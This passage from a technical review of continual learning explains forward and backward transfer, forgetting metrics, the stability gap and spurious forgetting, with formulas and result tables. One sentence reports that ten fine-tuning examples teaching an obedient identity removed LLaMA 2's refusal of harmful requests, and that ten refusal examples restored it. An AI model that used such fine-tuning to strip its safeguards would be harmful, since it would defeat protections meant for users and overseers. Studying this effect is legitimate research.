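D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data (both in characters), and N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, k is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model ten times larger therefore gets about 2.4 times as much effective data from the same pre-training. Ten times more fine-tuning data raises D_T only about 1.5 times, so the effective data from pre-training becomes smaller relative to the fine-tuning data. The formula is approximate. For the worked example, it gives a multiple of about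 475, roughly half the value Hernandez and colleagues read from their graph.

Pre-training could hurt performance when Python data was plentiful. Models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch if they had more than 100 million characters of Python to learn from. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pre-trained weights seem to have trouble adapting. However, they used training settings chosen for learning ordinary text from scratch, and they note that settings better suited to fine-tuning might remove the effect.

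Counting examples makes transfer easy to compare with the cost of collecting more data, but it leaves out the earlier training. The pre-training text contained 24 billion characters, while the worked example saved about 300 million characters of Python. Taylor and Stone distinguish between counting the total time, including the earlier tasks, and counting only the time on the new task. When the total is counted, pre-training looks wasteful if the model is used only for this one task, and much better if many later tasks use the same model.

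*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models test loss directly, without the conversion into data, as a function of the number of pre-training steps and the amount of fine-tuning data.

### Continual World

The best-known benchmark for forward transfer during learning is *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021). Wołczyk and colleagues thought that researchers had focused too much on forgetting, and that the tasks in existing benchmarks shared too little structure to help each other. In *Continual World*, a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks with everyday objects, such as hammering and closing a window, then repeats them in the same order. It trains for one million steps on each task in each pass. They chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for this budget, and ordered them to give a wide range of transfer between tasks.

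Their formula compares areas under the learning curve:

FT(j) = [A(j) − A_ref(j)] / [1 − A_ref(j)]

A(j) is the agent's average success rate over its million steps on task j, and A_ref(j) is the same average for an agent that learns task j from scratch. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over the reference, so a score of 1 means perfect performance from the first step and 0 means no difference from the reference. The formula gives about +0.25 for the task 2 curves above.

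The denominator also makes the score very sensitive to small changes on easy tasks. If the area falls by 0.1, the score is −0.25 when the reference area is 0.6, but −1.0 when it is 0.9. The lowest possible score is −1.5 in the first case and −9 in the second, while the highest is always 1. A single easy task can therefore dominate the average. An agent that gains 0.1 on the harder of these two tasks and loses 0.1 on the easier one has an average score of −0.375, although its average success rate hasn't changed. Wołczyk and colleagues exclude tasks with a reference area of exactly 1, where the formula would divide by zero, but the score is already very sensitive at 0.9.

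All the agents learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains two networks together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from them. The table shows some results after all 20 rounds of training.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with no protection against forgetting | 0.05 | 0.73 | +0.20 |
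| PackNet, which reserves and freezes some weights for each task | 0.80 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| L2, which discourages all weight changes equally | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory, which keeps all earlier experience for training | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning has the highest forward transfer and the lowest final success rate. This is possible because forward transfer is measured only while the agent is training on each task, so later forgetting doesn't affect it. Most of the methods that prevented forgetting made later tasks slower to learn. Perfect Memory scored −1.34, which on a task with a reference area of 0.6 would mean an average success rate of only 0.06.

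To estimate what a good method should achieve, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on every pair of tasks. For each task in the sequence, they took the transfer from the most helpful earlier task, then averaged these values to get a reference transfer of 0.46. An agent that combines knowledge from several tasks could exceed this reference, but none of the methods came close to it. Transfer was lower in the second round than in the first, even though the agents had already learned every task once. It fell from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. Loss of plasticity is one possible reason.

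Repeating tasks also makes forward and backward transfer hard to distinguish. What an agent learns between two visits to a task comes after the first visit and before the second, so its effect on that task is both backward and forward transfer. For this reason, *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026), which trains agents on repeating cycles of tasks, does not separate the two.

Forward transfer scores can depend heavily on details of the training procedure. SAC normally starts each task by taking 10,000 random actions to collect data, which takes up 1 per cent of the training time. In a follow-up study, *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) replaced the random actions with behaviour learned on earlier tasks. The agent tried out what it had learned and collected data with whichever behaviour earned the most reward. On the full sequence,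 this raised EWC's forward transfer from −0.14 to +0.28 but hardly changed PackNet's.

They also tested all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks (including each task followed by itself) to see which parts of the agent help with the next task. Keeping only the critic's weights gave an average forward transfer of 0.20, keeping only the actor's gave 0.06, and using only the old behaviour to collect the first data gave 0.09. All three together gave 0.35, the sum of the separate averages. But when the critic kept its old weights and could adjust only its output layer, the average was −1.29, and transfer was negative for every pair.

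Wołczyk and colleagues reached a forward transfer of 0.54 and a final success rate of 87 per cent by combining the best choices. The reference transfer also rose, from 0.46 to 0.55, when recalculated with the better data-collection method, so it is an estimate for one training procedure and not a fixed ceiling.

### Choosing the reference model

Every form of learning-time transfer can change sign if the reference model changes. If an agent's area on a task is 0.70 and the reference model's is 0.60, the agent's Continual World score is +0.25. If better settings then raise the reference model's area to 0.75, the agent's score drops to −0.20, even though its own learning hasn't changed.

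**Tuning.** Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the size of the training steps. The best settings for learning from scratch may be poor for fine-tuning, so it is fairer to spend equal effort tuning each model than to give both the same settings. The amount of tuning also matters. In experiments on Atari video games, researchers commonly test each setting for 200 million frames and then report results over the same number of frames. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent meant to learn continually can't be tuned on its whole future. All the algorithms did equally well when they allowed such tuning, but the ones designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when they limited tuning to a fraction of the agent's lifetime.

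If each reference model is as large as the network that learns the whole sequence, the reference models for ten tasks have ten times as many weights in total as that network. Van de Ven and colleagues, working with digits, instead split the same number of weights among the reference models, which makes each one weaker and positive transfer easier to find. An effect found at one size also may not hold at another. Hernandez and colleagues found that when data were plentiful, pre-training harmed only their small models.

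**Training budget.** A head start affects measured forward transfer most when training is short. With more data or more steps, the reference model has time to catch up, and the sign of the measured transfer may then depend on which learner plateaus higher.

### Conflicting results in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning had a forward transfer of +0.20 in Continual World, but *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reported that transfer was often negative with the same simulated robot arm. The paper used 24 tasks that an agent can learn from scratch within three million steps, with a success rate close to 1. In each of 780 experiments, an agent learned two of these tasks in turn. The paper measures transfer as the final success rate minus that of an agent trained from scratch. How negative it was depended on the tasks, their order and the learning algorithm, with PPO generally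 doing worse than SAC.

In one three-task experiment, agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed completely at pushing an object around a wall. They then did much better on a third task, closing a window, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to learn.

Ahn and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on three longer sequences: one with little negative transfer, one with a lot, and one with randomly chosen tasks. The scores were −0.10, −0.50 and −0.19 with SAC, and −0.38, −0.62 and −0.43 with PPO. They selected the first two for their level of negative transfer, so only the random one gives some idea of what is typical.

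The failures are real, but this measure can hardly detect a benefit. If the reference model already succeeds almost every time, an agent that learns the task in half the time scores about 0. The method that Ahn and colleagues propose is designed to score about 0. It resets the network before each new task, so that the agent learns from scratch, and then copies the new behaviour into a second network that retains all the tasks. The scores range from −0.04 to +0.03. Resetting prevents negative transfer to new tasks, but it also prevents the agent from using earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. The later conference version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that methods designed to increase positive transfer don't solve the problem either.

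Continual World used different tasks, trained for a third of the time, and measured transfer by the area under the curve, so the two sets of results don't show which difference caused the opposite signs. Calculating both scores from the same runs would at least separate the effect of the measure from the effects of the tasks and training time.

However, the measure can't be the whole explanation. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates a reference transfer as Continual World does, but for a different sequence of tasks with the same robot arm, and gets a negative value. Transfer was also negative for most individual pairs of tasks. The paper interprets this as a sign of considerable interference between the tasks. It explains that even transfer from a task to itself may not be high, because SAC discards its stored experience at the start of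 each task and collects new data with mostly random actions. On a sequence based on the Atari game *Space Invaders*, most pairs showed positive transfer.

Some recent reinforcement learning papers also use the zero-shot meaning of forward transfer. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trains robot models that take in images and written instructions. Its FWT measures improvement on future tasks before any training on them, so it can't be compared with a Continual World score.

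A change that gives an agent a better start on new tasks can also reduce how much it learns overall. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) varies how many different layouts, objects and maps an agent meets in its first set of tasks. With more variety, the agent's success rate dropped less between the end of the first set and the start of the next. Yet the agents with the most varied tasks learned the least over the whole sequence, regardless of network size.

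## Zero-shot generalisation as forward transfer

A model generalises zero-shot when it does a task it has never trained on. The 2017 FWT score measures how earlier tasks change this ability, by subtracting an untrained network's accuracy on a task from the model's accuracy just before it trains on that task. A score near zero can mean that the model learned nothing useful from the earlier tasks, or that it learned something useful that could not affect its accuracy before training on the new task.

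### What a model needs to do a new task

For zero-shot generalisation, the model has to be able to express the answer. An ordinary image classifier has one output per class, so without a zebra output it can't label a photograph "zebra", however well it recognises stripes and hooves. The model also needs some indication of which task to perform, because the same photograph of a dog on a sofa could be paired with a question about the dog's breed or about the room.

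Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call this information a task descriptor. The simplest descriptor is an integer that numbers the tasks, and a richer one could be a paragraph of natural language explaining how to solve the task. Unlike a task number, a written explanation can show how a new task relates to earlier ones, because the learner already knows many of the words from those tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used integer descriptors, so they expected little zero-shot transfer and left zero-shot learning to future research. Their rotated-digit tasks needed no descriptor, since every task was to recognise the same ten digits.

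*ConTinTin* (2022) studies the other extreme, where the model gets only a written instruction for each new task. The instruction can contain examples of good and bad answers, but there is no labelled training set, so success depends mostly on how well the model understands the instruction.

A language model can express almost any answer in words, and its prompt serves as the task descriptor, but the model must still be able to use the prompt. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) points out that base models such as GPT-3 can solve new tasks from a few examples but can't follow arbitrary instructions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions and suitable responses from many tasks, leads to strong zero-shot performance on tasks outside the training set.

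### New classes and changed inputs

In an appendix to *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) argue that the meaning of FWT depends on what changes between tasks. If every task introduces new classes, they consider transfer impossible. If the classes stay the same and only the inputs change, FWT can be informative, unless the change removes what the inputs had in common.

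The table gives some of their FWT scores in percentage points. DER++, their own method, stores earlier examples (here 5,120) together with the network's outputs on them.

| Sequence of tasks | What changes | No protection against forgetting | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, task unknown at the test | Classes | −9.1 | −11.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, task known at the test | Classes | −1.5 | +4.6 |
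| Digits with shuffled pixels | Inputs, beyond recognition | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Rotated digits | Inputs | +48.9 | +72.1 |

The scores in the first row look like harm, but they mostly reflect lost guesses. An untrained network that chooses among ten classes is right about a tenth of the time. A trained network has learned to answer only with classes it has seen, so on new classes it is almost always wrong. In the second row, the network only has to choose between the two classes of the current task, and both networks guess. (The +4.6 is probably noise, because DER++ scores −0.3 with 500 stored examples.)

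With the formula used here, this ignorance gives a score of −9 points. Without the baseline, the score is zero, as in the malware experiments of Asadi and colleagues.

On the rotated digits, the score is informative. The angles are random, so a new angle may be close to one from much earlier in the sequence. A network that has retained what it learned on the old angles will probably classify digits at the new angle more accurately, which would explain the higher score of DER++. Forgetting can therefore reduce forward transfer too.

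"Impossible" is too strong for transfer in general. In a network with a fixed set of outputs, accuracy before training can't reveal transfer to new classes, but earlier tasks can still help the network learn them. Buzzega and colleagues also give a practical reason for ignoring FWT: the network will eventually be trained on every class, so they care about its final accuracy. That reason doesn't apply if someone wants to use the model on unforeseen tasks.

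### Zero-shot success and fast learning

Zero-shot success and fast learning can each occur without the other. When Pan and colleagues gave a network ten new classes per task, it could only guess at first, yet with their method it ended 6.1 points above separately trained networks. By contrast, in the study of task diversity at the end of the last section, more varied training gave agents a better start on new tasks but less learning overall.

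The FWT score measures zero-shot performance, so it explains nothing to say, as people sometimes do, that a high score "enables" zero-shot learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reverse this, writing that positive forward transfer is possible when a model can learn zero-shot. If forward transfer instead means faster or better learning, the claim that it enables zero-shot learning is false as a general rule, since either can occur without the other. However, the same knowledge may improve both the first attempt and later learning.

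A pre-trained model can have high zero-shot accuracy on a task and still show negative forward transfer, if its accuracy on that task was higher before the sequence began.

### How later training erodes zero-shot ability

CLIP, which OpenAI pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs, can classify photographs into classes it was never explicitly trained to recognise. A user supplies the class names, and each becomes a sentence like "a photo of a zebra". A text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and an image encoder does the same for the photograph. CLIP then predicts the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the photograph's. Because the class names both describe the task and define the possible outputs, CLIP can be tested zero-shot on new classes.

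Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, examined what happens to this ability when CLIP continues to learn. They trained it on 11 datasets in alphabetical order, from aircraft models to types of scene, with 1,201 classes in total and 1,000 training steps per dataset. After each dataset they tested it on all 11, always telling it which dataset an image came from. They calculated three scores from the accuracy matrix:

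- **Transfer** is the average accuracy on datasets before CLIP trains on them. It averages the entries above the diagonal for each dataset, then averages over the datasets.
- **Average** is the mean of the whole matrix.
- **Last** is the mean of the last row.

The three-task example has a Transfer of 0.60, an Average of 0.78 and a Last of 0.84. Transfer is a raw accuracy, so it must be compared with the original CLIP's score. That baseline depends on the order of the datasets, because Transfer leaves out the first one. It is 69.4 per cent in alphabetical order, which leaves out the difficult aircraft dataset, and 65.4 per cent in a second order that begins with cars.

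The table shows results for the alphabetical order. The last three rows come from *CREST* (Mandalika, Schild and colleagues, 2026), and the others from Zheng and colleagues.

| Method | Transfer | Change from original CLIP | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no further training | 69.4 | 0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Plain training in sequence | 44.6 | −24.8 | 55.9 | 77.3 |
| iCaRL | 50.4 | −19.0 | 65.7 | 80.1 |
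| ZSCL (2023) | 68.1 | −1.3 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| GIFT (2025) | 69.3 | −0.1 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| DPW (2026) | 70.4 | +1.0 | 79.3 | 88.3 |
| CREST (2026) | 73.1 | +3.7 | 80.3 | 90.1 |

Plain training raised final accuracy on the 11 datasets by 12 points but lowered accuracy by nearly 25 points on datasets that CLIP had not yet been trained on. Storing examples of the earlier datasets, as iCaRL does, improved both results somewhat but still left Transfer 19 points below the original CLIP. ZSCL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, trains the model to keep matching a varied collection of other images and texts as the original CLIP does. The images need no labels, and the texts can even be random sentences. ZSCL also averages weights over the course of training and discourages large changes to them.

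Zheng and colleagues also expected damage to CLIP's features to make later tasks harder to learn, but their results show little sign of this on the scene dataset, the last in the sequence. After plain training on the other ten datasets, CLIP learned the scenes to just over 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.8 per cent for a copy of the original CLIP trained on that dataset alone. Before it trained on the scenes, its accuracy on them had averaged only about 46 per cent, against 65.2 per cent for the original. Forward transfer to this dataset was therefore strongly negative when measured by zero-shot accuracy, but close to zero when measured by accuracy after training.

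### Has erosion turned into improvement?

The newest methods appear to improve on the original CLIP, whereas earlier ones only limited the loss of zero-shot performance. The size of the improvement is uncertain, particularly for CREST. Mandalika and colleagues describe Transfer as accuracy "after the first task", which would leave out any decline later in the sequence.

Judging by their other scores, this seems to matter. A dataset's Average combines its accuracy before and after training. Handwritten digits are the eighth task, so seven of the 11 tests come before training on them. CREST has a final accuracy of 99.2 per cent on the digits but an Average of only 71.5. If its accuracy stayed near the final level after training, it must have averaged about 56 per cent beforehand, not the 67.1 per cent listed under Transfer. The same calculation for all the datasets gives CREST a Transfer of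 about 70, only slightly above that of the original CLIP. For DPW, the calculation reproduces the published 70.4.

CREST also protects zero-shot accuracy partly by relying less on what it has learned. When an image looks unlike those from earlier tasks, a gate reduces the learned changes to CLIP's image encoder, so the encoder behaves more like the original. Turning off this gate lowered Transfer from 72.8 to 69.1 in a harder version of the test, where the model has to identify the task itself. A gate that fully restored the original model on every new task would prevent any loss of zero-shot accuracy, but it would also make forward transfer relative to CLIP exactly zero.

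Other recent papers use only a few training examples per class. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a Transfer of 68.1 per cent with five examples per class, 1.3 points below the original CLIP. In the few-shot results of *Decomposing and Composing* (2026), which use the order beginning with cars, average accuracy on the 11 datasets after plain sequential training was 42.8 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for the original CLIP. On flowers, the figures were 14.0 and 71.0 per cent. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the trained models were tested without the task's identity, while the figures for the original CLIP match those that Zheng and colleagues obtained with it.

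### Forgetting or negative forward transfer?

Researchers disagree about what to call this erosion. Zheng and colleagues call it forgetting, because the model loses something it learned in pre-training. Their remedy, ZSCL, fits this description because it keeps the model close to its earlier state. *DIMoE-Adapters* (2026) likewise describes Transfer as a measure of how well a model *preserves* its zero-shot ability.

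The argument for calling this forward transfer is that the model has not yet been trained on the test tasks. *Beyond Anti-Forgetting* (2024) defines negative forward transfer as a decline on unseen tasks while a model learns new ones, and warns that methods aimed only at preventing forgetting may cause it. A separate name is useful because a method can retain the tasks in its sequence fairly well and still lose much of its ability on the rest, as the iCaRL result shows. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026) similarly defines Transfer as zero-shot performance on future tasks.

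Both sides calculate the same difference between a model's accuracy on a task before the sequence began and its accuracy on that task now. If pre-training counts as the first task, this difference is backward transfer, and the new datasets serve as a proxy test of what the model learned in pre-training. If the sequence starts with the first dataset after pre-training, the difference is forward transfer. The choice of reference model matters more than the name. Compared with an untrained network, which would get only a few per cent right, the CLIP model that fell to 44.6 per cent still has a forward transfer of about +40 points.

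"Forgetting" seems to describe the cause better, while "negative forward transfer" describes who will notice the loss. But readers may take the second term to mean that the model will also learn future tasks less well, and the scene dataset is a counterexample. "Change in zero-shot accuracy relative to the pre-trained model" is longer but unambiguous.

### Instruction tuning in sequence

The same question arises for models that answer in free text. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained models that take images and text on five skills in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images and telling the time. They monitored eight other benchmarks that the models never trained on, such as questions about charts and documents. (They call a drop on these benchmarks forgetting and a rise positive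 transfer, so the name depends on the sign.)

Training all the weights of the main model, LLaVA-OneVision, improved each new skill by 29.9 points on average, but accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by 27.4 points from 76.4. Training only the attention projections, which control how the model selects and combines information from its input, improved the new skills by 24.9 points and lowered accuracy on the other benchmarks by only 0.6. The effect of this restriction on the other benchmarks varied between models, from a 7.7-point loss for LLaVA-NeXT to a 0.6-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL.

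The model regained some of the lost accuracy when it trained on a different skill, even though it saw none of the old data again. Zhu and colleagues think that much of the loss comes from a shift in how the model answers. After training on counting, one version described an image as "There are 2 photos in the photo." It could still recognise the objects, but it strongly tended to answer with numbers. Across methods and training steps, losses on other benchmarks were larger when number words were more probable in ordinary captions (a rank correlation of 0.84). This correlation doesn't prove that the shift caused the losses, but training that kept the model's outputs close to their earlier values also prevented most of the loss. A model can therefore fail a zero-shot test because it no longer answers in a suitable form, even though it still has the knowledge.

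Averages over many abilities can hide both losses and gains. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports them separately for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models and calls the gains backward transfer. The model with 32 billion weights showed less forgetting than the one with 3 billion in the common-sense category (3.7 against 7.0), but more in the culture category (15.2 against 11.7).

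Training in sequence doesn't always damage performance on unseen tasks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model in one simulated environment after another. One experiment trained the model in two of five environments and tested it in the other three. The training order affected how well it did in those three, and it improved little in environments that were hard to generalise to. After training in all five in sequence, the model performed about as well as one trained on them together, with little forgetting. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so these results don't show whether a base model would do equally well.

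*CLASS-IT* (2025) found that very small language models did consistently better when they learned two instruction datasets in sequence than when they learned a mixture. This result combines zero-shot tests with tests after further training, so it doesn't measure zero-shot transfer alone. The best model was instruction-tuned, but instruction tuning had no clear overall advantage. Training on conversations before question answering seemed to work better than the reverse, though the datasets differed in size. A model trained only on question answering beat one trained on question answering and then conversations.

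## Catastrophic forgetting as negative backward transfer

Most researchers treat catastrophic forgetting as a large negative BWT, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did when they introduced the score. This works well in simple cases, such as when a network's accuracy on a task falls from 90 per cent to 20 per cent after it learns the next one. It works less well if accuracy on the task peaked some time after the network trained on it, if the network never learned the task well, or if the test later became harder. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether the network has lost its knowledge of the old task or only the ability to use it.

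### Measuring from the peak

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare the final accuracy on a task with the best earlier result, not with the accuracy right after training as BWT does. Their forgetting measure for task j is

F(j) = max[R(1,j), …, R(T−1,j)] − R(T,j)

and the overall score is the average over all tasks except the last. In the three-task example, accuracy on task 1 peaked at 0.93 after task 2 and ended at 0.70, a loss of 0.23. Accuracy on task 2 rose from 0.88 to 0.90, which counts as −0.02. The average is 0.105, while BWT is −0.09. The difference comes from the 0.03 that the network gained on task 1 and then lost again.

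The forgetting measure can't be smaller than −BWT, because a task's peak accuracy is at least as high as its accuracy right after training. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* points out that the two are equal when accuracy on each task peaks right after its own training and only falls from then on.

"Forgetting" has almost as many formulas as FWT. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, cite Chaudhry and colleagues for their forgetting score but print the formula for −BWT, which gives 0.09 in the example. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* counts forgetting as zero when a task's final accuracy is above its earlier level, which gives 0.115. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) lists both BWT and the forgetting measure, and adds relative forgetting, the drop in accuracy since training divided by the accuracy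 right after training. Task 1's relative forgetting is 22 per cent.

### Forgetting little by learning little

Suppose another network learns tasks 1 and 2 of the example only to an accuracy of 0.55 and stays there. Its BWT and forgetting are both zero, so it beats the example network on both scores. Methods that strongly discourage changes to the weights can produce this result, since they also make new tasks hard to learn. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with a second score, intransigence, which measures the inability to learn a new task:

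I(j) = J(j) − R(j,j)

J(j) is the accuracy on task j of a reference model trained on the data from tasks 1 to j together. If J(2) is 0.93, the example network has an intransigence of 0.05 on task 2, and the network that barely learns has one of 0.38.

Chaudhry and colleagues treat negative intransigence as positive forward transfer. Like Pan and colleagues' learning-time score, intransigence uses the accuracy right after training, but its reference model has also learned the earlier tasks and can benefit from them. The two measures can therefore give forward transfer opposite signs. On task 3, the example network scored 0.92 and a separate model scored 0.90, so forward transfer is +0.02 by Pan and colleagues' formula. If the jointly trained model scored 0.94, intransigence would also be +0.02, which counts as negative forward transfer.

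### When the test gets harder

In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among more classes after every task, so its accuracy on old tasks tends to fall even if it has forgotten nothing. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a classifier that guesses at random. With five tasks of two classes each, it scores 50 per cent on the first task at the start, when there are two possible answers, and 10 per cent at the end, when there are ten. Its average forgetting is 16 points and its BWT is −16 points, even though it never learned anything.

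A trained network can lose accuracy for a similar reason. If it learns to tell cats from dogs and then cows from horses, it may start labelling some cats as cows, because it was never trained to tell cats from cows. It may still tell cats from dogs well.

Michel and colleagues propose dividing the forgetting score by the random classifier's, then rescaling the result to match the ordinary score at the end of the sequence. This makes stages of a sequence easier to compare. But the final score stays the same, so the random classifier still ends up with 16 points of forgetting. Retesting the old tasks with predictions limited to their own classes would be a more direct check. If accuracy recovers, the network can still tell those classes apart.

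### Temporary drops at task switches

The accuracy matrix records accuracy only at the end of each task. De Lange and colleagues tested networks after every training step and found that accuracy on old tasks often collapsed just after a new task began, then partly recovered. They call this pattern the stability gap. It occurred with several kinds of methods designed to prevent forgetting, including replay, GEM and EWC.

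De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks, and it ended with an average accuracy of 32.9 per cent. They also recorded the lowest accuracy on each old task at any point after the network had learned it, and these minimums averaged 0.5 per cent. When they tested only every 1,000 steps, the average was 3.6 per cent, so infrequent tests miss some of the lowest accuracies.

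One explanation for why performance on old tasks falls and then recovers is that the network already does well on them when a new task begins. The old examples therefore hardly change the weights, while the new examples change them a great deal. The old examples start to counteract those changes only after performance on them has suffered. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) gives a similar account of a language model whose scores on common-sense tasks fell and then recovered while it trained on medical text.

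*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found that the gap remains, with severe drops, even when the network keeps training on all the old data together with the new. Accuracy can also drop when the tasks don't differ. *Chunking* (2023) split data from a single distribution into successive portions, and in all but one of its plots accuracy dropped sharply when the network moved on to a new portion.

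Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in agents that learn balancing tasks, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Each new task changed only how the agent's observations were encoded. All four learning algorithms showed the gap, even though the agents kept training on every earlier task. For two of the algorithms, Pusch and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the weights before and after the new task. On average, these networks did about as well on the first task as the networks at either end of the line. So there was a path without the drop, but training didn't follow it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports much smaller drops when the new task is introduced gradually, by slowly raising the weight given to new examples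 from zero.

BWT does not capture this gap, which matters a great deal if the system has to keep working while it learns, but hardly matters if the network is used only after training has ended.

### Lost knowledge or lost access

Psychologists distinguish memories that are gone from memories that a person can't retrieve at the moment. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) observes that continual learning research mostly resembles the first view, in which new material displaces old material from a limited store. Several experiments suggest that the second view also applies to neural networks.

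Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of catastrophic forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university, and trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people (task 0), followed by questions about 20,000 new people (task 1). Within the first 150 steps of task 1, accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

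To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng, Cai and colleagues took copies of the model at various points, retrained them briefly on the questions about half of task 0, and tested them on the other half. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent for the copy taken after 150 steps and 96 per cent for the one taken at the end of task 1. The model had kept almost all the facts but could no longer produce them when asked. They call this spurious forgetting, and say that the model lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task.

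This is stronger evidence than the quick relearning Hetherington and Seidenberg observed in early networks, because there the network was retrained on the same material it was tested on. It also fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a model trained on counting kept answering with numbers. Safety training can be lost and regained in a similar way. The chat model LLaMA 2 went from refusing 100 per cent of harmful requests to refusing none after training on ten examples that taught it to adopt an obedient identity. Training on ten refusals raised the rate to about 99 per cent.

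The facts are still there, but they aren't easy to use. On the invented biographies, plain sequential training left task 0 accuracy at 11 per cent. Freezing the lowest layers of the model, where the damage seemed to begin, raised it to 44 per cent, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77. Freezing the bottom three layers of a larger model improved its score on a sequence of instruction-tuning tasks from 47 to 53, but reduced its success at learning edited facts from 62 to 54 per cent.

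Accuracy can also hide how close a wrong answer was to being right. In *The Gentle Collapse*, Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models that misclassify an image. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 and a wrong one 0.49, while the second gives the correct class 0.05 and a wrong one 0.70. Their confusion margin, which is 1 plus the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability, is 0.99 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, classes with an accuracy of exactly zero had margins as high as 0.85, and the middle half of these margins fell between 0.32 and 0.50.

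Anwar and colleagues used trends in such measures to decide which classes to replay more often. Their best-known variant, based on the rank of the correct class, reduced forgetting from 53.2 to 44.5 points compared with uniform replay. The ordinary training loss did equally well, at 43.7, so researchers may not need a new measure to get most of this benefit. Small margins of error don't prove that a class would be quick to relearn. A recovery test like the one on biographies would measure that directly.

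### Why positive backward transfer is rare

Training on later tasks can often improve accuracy on the old task only slightly, because that accuracy is already close to its maximum. The old data are usually absent too, so training does not reward improvement on the old task, and any gain is a side effect.

Many methods also rule out gains by design. If a method freezes the weights that an old task uses, its BWT on that task is zero, however useful the later tasks might have been. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, only two of the methods compared could have improved on earlier tasks at all, and both forgot a considerable amount. (A method can still improve a task with frozen weights if it lets that task draw on parts learned later, as ensembles of representations do.)

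Gains are easier to find when later tasks mostly add data for the same problem. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, trained networks on a version of CLEAR in which the same 100 classes recur every year. Plain sequential training raised accuracy on earlier years by an average of 5.1 points. The network never saw the old photographs again, so this improvement can't have come from extra practice on stored examples, which is a possible explanation for GEM's small gains. When the network had been pre-trained on a large collection of photographs, the change was close to zero, probably because it had less to gain.

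Related tasks aren't enough, at least in the prompt tuning experiments in *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (Tiwari and Ji, 2026). Prompt tuning keeps a language model's weights fixed and learns a "soft prompt" for each task, a short series of vectors placed before the input. Most such methods freeze each prompt after its task ends. Tiwari and Ji instead kept adjusting an earlier task's prompt while the model trained on a later, related task.

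| Earlier task | Later task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Amazon reviews | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews | 60.3% | 48.2% |
| IMDb film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| BoolQ reading questions | MultiRC reading questions | 83.2% | 79.2% |

The size of these losses is uncertain because another table in the same paper shows gains of 1.0 and 0.5 points for the first two pairs, also with unrestricted updates. The effect was therefore small at best.

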